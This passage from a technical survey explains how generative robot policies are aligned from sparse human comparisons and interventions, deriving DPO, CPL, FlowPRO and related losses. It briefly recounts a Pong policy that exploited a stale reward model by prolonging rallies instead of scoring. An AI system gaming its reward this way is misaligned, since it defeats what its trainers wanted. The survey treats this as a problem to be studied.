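# Aligning generative robot control policies from sparse human feedback

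## Generative robot policies and the cost of human feedback

A generative robot policy is a learned controller that turns random noise and the robot's observations into actions. Engineers train these controllers mainly by imitation. People guide a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements. The two common designs are diffusion policies and flow-matching policies, and many of the largest robot models now contain one or the other. Generative policies still often fail on objects and layouts outside their training data. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained policies on eight real manipulation tasks, and success rates ranged from 13% on packing a toolbox to 76% on stacking Jenga blocks.

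Aligning a generative robot policy means changing it so that it does what its users want, whether it currently fails at the task or does it in a way they dislike. People can give feedback by judging which of several behaviours is better, or by taking over the robot and showing it what to do. Both take time, so researchers look for methods that need only a little of either. The older alternative collects many judgements, trains a second network to predict them, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximise a numerical reward), using that network's scores as the reward. Whether a few judgements or takeovers can achieve the same result depends on what they contain and on what else the experiment used.

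### Why imitation fails away from the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats control as supervised learning. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's actions from the observations recorded during the demonstrations. But a policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre too far left, the network receives an observation that no demonstration contained. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the one after that worse still.

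Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the damage as a bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy errs in states the expert visits, let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ then exceeds the expert's cost $J(\pi^*)$ by at most a term that grows with the square of the task's length:

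$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

If errors did not compound, the extra term would be $T\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.1, whereas compounding can raise it to as much as 10. The bound is tight because some problems do show quadratic growth. More demonstrations of the same kind lower $\epsilon$, but the bound still grows with the square of $T$.

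### From noise to an action chunk

A second problem with demonstrations is that people do the same task in different ways. In the Push-T test task, a robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round the block on the left or the right. A network that outputs the average of its training examples would steer between the two routes and hit the block. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) avoided this by sampling actions from the policy instead of averaging. The policy learned both routes and committed to one in each rollout (one attempt at a task).

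Training starts from a demonstrated action sequence. The training program adds a known amount of random noise to it, and the network learns to predict the noise from the corrupted sequence and the robot's observation. At run time the process goes the other way. The policy starts from pure noise $A^K$ and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of $K$ steps:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

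Here $O$ is the observation, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the noise-predicting network, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are coefficients that depend on the step, and the last term adds a small amount of fresh noise. For their real-robot experiments, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps and used 10 at run time. Those 10 steps took about 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

The output $A^0$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy generates together. If the policy sampled each action separately, it could draw one action from the left-hand route and the next from the right-hand one, which would make the arm jitter. The robot usually executes only the first part of a chunk before it observes the scene again and generates another. In *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the robot executed ten actions of each chunk at 30 actions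 per second, so it replanned every third of a second.

Flow matching reaches the same end by a smoother path. During training, the program draws a noise sample $z$ and a demonstrated chunk $a$ and joins them by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The direction of travel along that line is $a - z$. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this direction from the current point, the time and the observation $s$, which gives it a velocity at every point in the space of possible chunks. To act, the policy draws noise $w$, takes it as the starting point $x_0$, and moves with the velocity until $t$ reaches 1, where $x_1$ is the finished chunk:

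$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v_\theta(x_t,t,s)$$

A computer follows it in $K$ short straight moves, known as Euler steps, each of length $\Delta t = 1/K$:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\, v_\theta(x_t,t,s)$$

Robot policies typically take about ten steps to turn noise into an action. These steps are deterministic, so for a given observation, the initial noise determines the action. Some methods use this to steer a policy by choosing its noise, without changing its weights.

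The price of this flexibility is that nobody can easily say how probable a given action is. An older kind of policy outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the probability density of any action follows from a one-line formula. A flow-matching policy defines its density only indirectly:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \mathcal{N}(w;0,I) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,s)\,dt$$

Evaluating this for a particular action requires finding the noise $w$ that leads to it, but Murray and colleagues point out that the map from noise to action has no closed-form inverse. They recover $w$ by working backwards through the ten Euler steps and solving each one iteratively. The integral, which measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path, is even harder to compute because an exact value requires one derivative per dimension of the chunk at every step. In NVIDIA's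 GR00T N1.7, the noise has 5,280 dimensions. A diffusion policy that injects fresh noise during sampling is no easier to evaluate, because many sequences of intermediate samples can end in the same action.

Imitation does not have this difficulty because its loss only requires the network to predict noise or a direction. Feedback methods often do, since many of them try to make good actions more probable and bad ones less probable. Direct preference objectives, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward network, contain the log-probabilities explicitly.

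Generative robot policies are often very large. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a pretrained policy that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. Two that recur in recent experiments are $\pi_{0.5}$, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April as an open model for humanoid robots. Both attach a flow-matching action generator to a network that already handles images and text. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.7 has 3 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data. Google DeepMind's latest VLA, a closed model, can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

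Before any human feedback, a large pretrained policy (the base policy) can already roughly grasp and place objects, so a few corrections may be enough to fix a particular fault. But training on those few corrections can also do harm. Murray and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning, which continues the imitation training on newly chosen actions, tends to erode skills the base policy already had. It also takes a lot of compute for a model of this size.

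### Comparisons

A preference label records that a person finds one behaviour better than another, or picks the best from a batch. To learn from such labels, most studies assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. Each behaviour $\sigma$ has a hidden score $R(\sigma)$, usually the sum of a reward over its time steps, and the chance that a person prefers the first of two behaviours depends only on the gap between their scores:

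$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring behaviour, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the labels people gave as likely as possible. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine the order of the scores and the gaps between them, but not an absolute standard. A policy can therefore win every comparison and still be bad at the task.

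The assumption that people judge by summed reward is convenient but probably wrong in detail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments by Knox and colleagues in which human choices followed regret more closely than summed reward. Regret is the gap between what the robot did and the best it could have done from where it started. A clip that starts with the gripper next to the target may earn more reward through mediocre movements than a clip that shows an excellent recovery from a bad start, even though the recovery has lower regret.

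Clip length also affects how useful a label is. A label on a whole rollout doesn't show which moment earned it, but a very short clip gives the judge little information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that the system learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and settled on clips of one to two seconds.

### Interventions

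In an intervention, a person takes over during a rollout, and the actions they give while in control are the correction. The idea goes back to DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed to address compounding errors. DAgger runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the training set, retrains on the full set and repeats. The training data then include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Under suitable conditions, the extra cost falls from $T^2\epsilon$ to about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to later costs if the expert acts from then on.

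If the expert can recover from a slip in a few steps, as with a misaligned plug, $u$ stays small and the gain is large. If the slip is beyond repair, as with a dropped glass, $u$ can grow as large as $T$ and the gain vanishes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that this limit applies to every algorithm, including DAgger: in the worst case, none improves on behaviour cloning's quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. The benefit of corrections therefore depends on the task as much as on the method.

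DAgger works better with a computer expert than with a human one. In its basic form, the person keeps giving the right action while the robot does something else, so the person's corrections have no immediate effect. In another version, control switches between the person and the robot at random, which the person perceives as lag and tends to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", therefore lets the person decide when to take control. The person watches, takes over when the robot enters a dangerous state, and keeps full control until the robot is safe again. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training set.

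The experiments tested the human-gated scheme on a car weaving between stationary obstacles, both in simulation and on a real vehicle that drove among simulated obstacles. Each method started with 10,000 expert action labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy left the road and collided less often than policies trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in its later rounds, which the paper tentatively attributes to the perceived lag. Human gating works only where a person can spot danger and react in time, but most later work on robot corrections still uses it.

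### The full preference-based pipeline

The standard against which sparse methods have to measure themselves has three steps.

1. The robot, or a simulation of it, produces rollouts, and people compare pairs of clips from them.
2. A network called the reward model learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict the labels, normally through the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

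Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at once, sending new behaviour to the judges while training continued. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, the policy found behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on and scored too highly. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Besides providing labels, the judges therefore have to be available for as long as training lasts.

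*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels by letting the simulated robot explore before anyone judged it and by rescoring all its past experience whenever the reward model changed. The label counts from the two papers still serve as reference points.

| Study | Task | Labels per task | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot control | 700 | Mostly contractors |
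| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | The authors |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated walking and running | 400–1,400 | A script |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated manipulation | 2,500–50,000 | A script |
| Lee and colleagues | New behaviours, such as waving a leg | 50–200 | The authors |

These historical figures need careful interpretation. All the policies were trained from scratch, so they had to learn from the labels everything that a pretrained policy now starts with. The largest label counts are for manipulation, the kind of task closest to current robot work, but all of those labels came from a script with access to the true reward, and real people are less consistent. On the simulated robots, Christiano's team found that human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient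 as scripted ones, except on one task, where they were more efficient.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, 700 labels take less than an hour and 50,000 take between 42 and 69 hours. The paper estimates the labour for 5,000 Atari labels at about 36 dollars and the computing at about 25 dollars.

On a physical robot, the third step is the heavier burden. The Atari policies trained for 50 million time steps at 15 per second, or more than 900 hours of play. A simulator can run faster than real time, but a real arm would need over five weeks of continuous operation, with someone nearby to stop it from breaking things. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes human labelling as the main bottleneck for generative policies.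 Much recent work tries to do without the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning, or both.

### What "sparse" measures

There is no agreed threshold for calling feedback sparse. Studies report their feedback budget, the amount of human input they used, in four units: pairs of behaviours that a person compared, rollouts that a person ranked, intervention episodes (rollouts in which a person took over at least once), and seconds of takeover. There is no fixed way to convert between these units.

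Pairs vary in how long they take to judge and how many training examples they yield. A pair may consist of two one-second clips, which a person can judge in a few seconds, or two complete rollouts that take minutes to watch. *RoDiF* (2026) turns one label on two trajectories of $T$ steps into $T$ comparisons by assuming that each action in the better trajectory is probably better than the action at the same step in the worse one. With 200 steps, one human judgement becomes 200 training examples. Many of these may be wrong, since a rollout that fails at the last moment can be faultless until then.

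A ranking of ten rollouts implies 45 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. If the first rollout beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. The full ranking carries about 22 bits of information, roughly half of what 45 independent yes-or-no answers could carry.

Interventions show the problem most clearly. Tang and colleagues collected 50 intervention episodes for each task, each with two to five seconds of takeover. They cut the human actions into overlapping windows of ten steps and paired each window with what the robot's own policy would have proposed from the same starting state, labelling the human version as better. At 30 actions per second, one unbroken takeover of that length yields between 51 and 141 pairs. The feedback for one task can therefore be reported as 50 episodes, two to four minutes of takeover, or as many as 7,000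 pairs. All three are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could think the method needs very little feedback or quite a lot.

The units of feedback differ in content as well as size. A single comparison supplies at most one bit of information, whereas a correction specifies a movement, with a value for every joint or direction at every step. But a correction needs someone who can operate the robot well, and many people can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one. A budget of 20 corrections requires different people and a different amount of their time than a budget of 20 comparisons.

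Headline numbers also omit other inputs, most obviously demonstrations, but also unlabelled rollouts. Before any intervention, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 50 expert demonstrations of each task, and they used the same demonstrations again when training on the corrections. Luu and colleagues compute preference labels from how far each rollout progresses along a demonstrated path, so their method needs no human preference labels, but it does need a small set of expert demonstrations and a large collection of the policy's own rollouts. In simulation, those rollouts require only computing time.

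On a real robot, someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. The same person often has to record whether the attempt succeeded, and that record is itself a label. Murray and colleagues used 5 to 20 intervention episodes per task in their real-robot trials. They draw half of every training batch from rollouts that succeeded without help, so someone or something has to identify those successes. An operator who takes over for three seconds has also been watching the robot until then, ready to act, and a budget stated in seconds of takeover omits that time.

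## How a comparison becomes a training signal: the derivations

A label can change a policy only through a loss function, the number that training lowers by adjusting the network's weights. The full preference-based pipeline uses one loss for the reward model and another for the policy, while direct preference methods need only the policy loss. A formula connects each reward function to the policy that is best under it, so fitting the policy to comparisons replaces fitting a separate reward model. The formula contains the log-probabilities of actions, which diffusion and flow-matching policies do not readily provide, so the robot versions use an approximation.

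### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method of that name (DPO) for language models. The same argument works for a robot that produces an action chunk $a$ in a state $s$, meaning its current observation and instruction. The aim is to earn a high reward $r$ without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the policy before training:

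$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it becomes large when the new policy often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

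This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each action reweighted by its reward. If the reference policy chooses equally between two actions and one earns 1 more than the other, the best policy chooses the better one 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$.

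Computing $Z(s)$ would mean adding up every possible action, which is too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. If both actions start from the same state, they share the same $Z(s)$, and it cancels. Putting the network $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$:

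$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log S\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The two terms inside it are implicit rewards, $r^+$ for the preferred action and $r^-$ for the rejected one.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $S(r^- - r^+)$. The weight is one half at the start, when the policy still equals the reference. It approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly and 0 once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

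The shortcut does not restrict which preferences the policy can learn. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the state produce the same comparisons and have the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each such family of rewards has one member in DPO's form. But the best policy can only reweight what the reference policy already does. If the reference takes an action once in a million attempts, the reward for that action must exceed the alternatives by about $14\beta$ before the best policy takes it half the time. This limit matters for interventions, since people often take over because the right action lies outside the policy's effective support, the behaviour it produces with more than negligible probability.

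### Contrastive preference learning

When a person compares two clips, the robot usually passes through different states in each, so $Z(s)$ no longer cancels. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) overcomes this by assuming that people prefer the clip with less regret, rather than the one with more reward.

The regret of a clip is a sum over its steps. At each step, the advantage $A^*(s,a)$ measures how the expected future reward changes if the robot takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. The advantages over a clip add up to its regret with the sign reversed. CPL combines this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy also earns a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the optimal policy satisfies a simple identity:

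$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The log-probabilities of the optimal policy can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model. With $i$ counting the steps of a clip, and without discounting of later steps, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log S\left(\alpha\sum_i \log\pi_\theta(a_i^+ \mid s_i^+) - \alpha\sum_i \log\pi_\theta(a_i^- \mid s_i^-)\right)$$

The regret assumption makes this work. When the outcome of each action is certain, the total reward of a clip equals its total advantage plus the value of its first state minus the value of its last. If people judged clips by total reward, those two values would remain in the formula, and a second network would have to learn them.

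DPO is the special case of CPL in which each clip has one step, both clips start from the same state, and a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus. Dividing every probability in the CPL loss by the reference policy's probability gives a multi-step version of DPO, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on. It is less certain how well the regret model fits people's judgments. Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on existing sets of 100 or 500 human labels, and it did poorly on one walking task. They suspect that the person who labelled that task followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging how good each clip was.

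### Prediction error in place of probability

The policies in the CPL experiments output a Gaussian distribution centered on a single predicted action. On the simulated manipulation tasks, the distribution's width was fixed, so an action's log-probability was, apart from constants, its negative squared distance from the prediction. A generative policy has no single predicted action, but its training loss is also a squared error, and several methods use that error as a stand-in for the log-probability.

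Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 for image generators, under the name Diffusion-DPO. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, worked through similar steps for robots:

1. They assign the reward to the whole path from noise to action, not just to the finished action. Each denoising step follows a bell curve with a known centre, so the probability of a path is a product of simple terms.
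2. The loss should average over all the paths by which the policy could have reached the action, but nobody can sample these directly. They replace them with the paths that training uses, which start from the action and add noise.
3. They move the average over noise levels outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the loss from the previous step.
4. The remaining comparison between bell curves reduces to the squared error of the predicted noise. The exact calculation gives each noise level its own weight, which the practical loss drops.

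D3PO, another method for image generators, stays closer to the original formula. It treats each denoising step as a separate action and applies DPO to the probability of that step, which is easy to compute. Training therefore requires the intermediate samples that led to the finished action. A robot can save these samples for its own actions, but a person's correction has none because it wasn't produced by denoising.

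Flow-DPO applies the substitution to flow matching and comes from video generation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, brought it to vision-language-action models. The velocity-prediction error is the usual flow-matching training loss for a single chunk, averaged over the noise $z$ and the time $t$:

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left[\left\|v_\theta(x_t,t,s) - (a-z)\right\|^2\right]$$

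The implicit reward of a chunk depends on how far this error has fallen below the reference network's:

$$r_\theta = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$$

It is positive if the current network predicts the path to this chunk better than the reference network, and negative if worse. Both networks' errors are easy to estimate from random draws of noise and time, without inverting the flow or computing the integral in the exact log-probability.

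The substitution assumes that a change in prediction error reflects a change in log-probability. This is partly justified for diffusion policies, because the properly weighted noise-prediction error gives a lower bound on the log-probability. But a preference loss subtracts one bound from another, and the result is not a bound on the difference in log-probability, since the bound may be tighter for one action than for the other. The second of the four steps also requires that the policy has fitted its data well and stays close to that fit. Preference training is meant to move the policy, so the approximation is safest at the start of training.

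For flow matching, Wu and colleagues treat the velocity error as a surrogate for the negative log-probability, up to a constant. They take this assumption from the earlier image and video methods and do not prove it for robot policies. The constant may differ between actions as long as it is the same for the current and reference networks, because it then cancels in the reward. If the constant changes as the network trains, the implicit reward can rise without the action becoming more likely.

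### When a lower loss means a worse policy

A small example shows a weakness that DPO has even with exact probabilities. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the reference network has an error of 0.40 on both the preferred and the rejected chunk. The implicit reward is then $5 \times (0.40 - \ell_\theta)$. The table compares the untrained policy with two possible results of training. Its last row adds a regulariser, a penalty explained in the next part.

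| | Before training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on preferred chunk | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Error on rejected chunk | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gap between the rewards | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DPO loss plus regulariser | 2.08 | 1.74 | 2.49 |

In case A, the policy has moved towards the preferred chunk and away from the rejected one, as intended. In case B, it has moved away from both, but further from the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which is larger in B, so the loss is lower for B.

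Adding the same constant to both actions' log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine how likely either action should be. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. If both actions become less likely, other actions must become more likely. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy that chooses each of those two half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that chooses each of them 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time. For a robot, the third action could be any movement that nobody has judged.

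Training can reach case B even though every DPO step pushes the preferred action's likelihood up. The same weights produce both actions, and two chunks that start from the same state are often similar, so a change that makes the rejected chunk less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. Once the gap is wide, the DPO gradient is too weak to do much to raise the preferred chunk's likelihood again. Its weight in case B is only 0.12, compared with 0.50 at the start.

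Experiments show this drift. When Guo and colleagues trained a language model with DPO, its answers became much longer while their quality fell. Shan and colleagues trained simulated robots on a similar loss without a regulariser and found that noise-prediction error rose on both preferred and rejected clips, even though the policy ordered more pairs correctly. On a real packing task, Wu and colleagues saw the implicit reward of the preferred actions fall to around −100. With their $\beta = 3.5$, that means a velocity error about 57 higher than the reference network's. The resulting policy succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 94% for the policy trained with their full loss.

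Hejna and colleagues had already proposed a simple remedy for CPL, multiplying the rejected clip's total log-probability by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If both clips' totals fall by $\delta$, the difference between the preferred total and the scaled rejected total shrinks by $(1-\lambda)\delta$ instead of staying the same, so the loss rises. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the modified loss is therefore lower for those that keep the actions in the compared clips likely.

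### The proximal regulariser

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the small number of labelled pairs. They show that DPO's loss, if it covered every possible pair of responses, would have the same gradient as the sum of two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_a\left[w(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,S(r_\theta(a)-r_\theta(a'))\right)\right]$$

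Here $w(a)$ is the average probability that $a$ wins a comparison, minus one half. The left-hand part uses the preferences to make winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely. The right-hand part is a regulariser that needs no labels. It compares the preference that the policy implies for each pair with a 50/50 preference, and over all pairs it is zero only if the policy equals the reference. Ordinary DPO estimates the regulariser from the labelled pairs alone, where it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so their absolute probabilities can drift.

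Evaluating every possible response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues group all the unlabelled responses into a single "hyper-response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. They prove that, if the regulariser has enough weight, the loss has a minimum that determines the absolute probabilities. At this minimum, the hyper-response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by some factor. The corresponding factor is larger for responses that win on average and smaller for those that lose.

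Wu and colleagues adapted this to robots. Action chunks are continuous, so any two individual chunks have a total probability of zero. The hyper-response then has a probability of 1 under both policies, and its implicit reward is $\beta\log 1 = 0$. Comparing each labelled chunk with it at even odds gives the proximal regulariser, on the right of this formula:

$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\log S(r^+ - r^-) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r\in\{r^+,\,r^-\}}\left[\log S(r) + \log S(-r)\right]$$

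For each chunk, the regulariser is lowest at $r = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and it grows equally in both directions. In case A, it adds 0.72 for the preferred chunk and 0.81 for the rejected one, bringing the total to 1.74. In case B, it adds 0.81 and 1.55, bringing the total to 2.49. This reverses the ranking, and B's total is even higher than the untrained policy's 2.08. If training could set both rewards freely, the total would be lowest at about 0.76 for the preferred chunk and −0.76 for the rejected one, close to case A. The DPO loss alone has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it.

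The full FlowPRO loss, RPRO, adds ordinary imitation of the preferred chunk:

$$L_{\text{RPRO}} = \lambda_{\text{PRO}}\,L_{\text{PRO}} + \lambda_{\text{SFT}}\,\ell_\theta(s,a^+)$$

Wu and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{PRO}}$ to 1/3 and $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$ to 1. The totals in the table omit the imitation term, which would add 0.30 to A and 0.60 to B, widening the difference between the cases. The regulariser keeps the policy near the reference, whereas the imitation term moves it towards the demonstrated action.

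The step from text to continuous actions is mathematically correct, but it weakens the guarantee. With text, any probability that the labelled responses lose must go to the hyper-response, so the regulariser can limit the total shift. With continuous actions, the hyper-response has probability 1 wherever the policy places its actions, so the regulariser controls only the prediction error on the labelled chunks. Whether nearby movements also stay close to the reference depends on how smoothly the network generalises.

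### Why identical pairs cancel

A correction shows a good action at each state it passes through, but no bad one. The original demonstrations have the same gap. Wu and colleagues fill it by using the good chunk twice, as both the preferred and the rejected action. The gradient of the contrastive term $-\log S(r^+ - r^-)$ is

$$-S(r^- - r^+)\left(\nabla_\theta r^+ - \nabla_\theta r^-\right)$$

When the two chunks are identical, the two gradients in the bracket cancel. The contrastive term stays at $\log 2$ whatever the weights are, so it contributes no gradient, and only the regulariser and the imitation term remain. One loss can therefore handle comparisons, corrections and demonstrations together, and nobody has to invent a bad action for every good one.

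The reward is a multiple of the prediction error, so the gradients of the two remaining terms lie along the same line:

$$\left[\lambda_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda_{\text{PRO}}\,\frac{\beta}{2}\left(2S(r)-1\right)\right]\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(s,a)$$

With the FlowPRO settings, the factor in brackets lies between 0.42 and 1.58. The regulariser therefore slows imitation by up to 58% when the policy already predicts the chunk better than the reference does, and speeds it up by as much as 58% when the policy predicts it worse. It never reverses the direction, so on these examples it can slow the policy's movement but doesn't firmly limit how far the policy can move.

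### Forward and reverse KL

In 2024, before FlowPRO, Shan and colleagues had already tried to stop the drift by changing the KL penalty. Their method, FKPD, reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence. DPO starts from the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new policy's actions. FKPD uses the forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's actions:

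$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The part that depends on $\theta$ is an imitation loss on the reference policy's actions. The reference policy was itself an imitation of a dataset, so Shan and colleagues use the dataset's actions instead. Let $e_\theta$ be the noise-prediction error and $e_\theta^+$ and $e_\theta^-$ its values on the preferred and the rejected clip. With $\rho$ and $\mu$ as adjustable coefficients, the objective is

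$$L = -\log S\left(-\rho\,(e_\theta^+ - e_\theta^-)\right) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}\left[e_\theta\right]$$

The final version moves the dataset term inside the logistic function to make tuning easier. If the error rises on both preferred and rejected clips, the dataset term rises too, which rules out the shortcut in case B.

The two divergences penalise different changes. In the Push-T task, the reference policy goes round the block on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A new policy that always goes left has a reverse KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never goes right. A policy that follows the reference half the time and otherwise makes movements the reference never makes has a forward KL of 0.69 and an infinite reverse KL. In theory, the reverse KL therefore protects better against unfamiliar movements.

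Shan and colleagues found the opposite in practice. They compared FKPD with a version of Diffusion-DPO, which uses the reverse KL, on six simulated tasks using preference labels generated by a script. On the three walking tasks, FKPD ended 15% to 75% above its score at the start of preference training, while the reverse-KL version ended 34% to 89% below. On the three manipulation tasks, both methods improved, and the reverse-KL version was slightly ahead on pressing a button. Without any regulariser, performance got worse on every task.

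The likely explanation is that DPO never computes the reverse KL on the new policy's own actions. The penalty appears in the loss only through the reference policy's log-probabilities, or prediction errors, on the labelled pairs. These fixed numbers shift the gap but, as Shan and colleagues point out, do not directly control the error across the dataset. Their experiment therefore compares a penalty that acts on the training data with one that has little effect when labels are few. It is good evidence for an explicit anchor, but it does not show that the forward KL would still do better if training also computed the reverse KL on fresh actions from the policy. FlowPRO's imitation term, which also covers the original demonstrations, serves much the same purpose as FKPD's dataset term.

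### One label for a whole trajectory

When a person compares two complete rollouts, the label applies to the rollouts as wholes, not to their individual states. GRAPE, a 2024 method for vision-language-action models, trains on this label directly by adding up the log-probability ratios along each trajectory and putting the two totals into a DPO loss. Wu and colleagues object that this dilutes the signal at each state, because the loss constrains only the totals.

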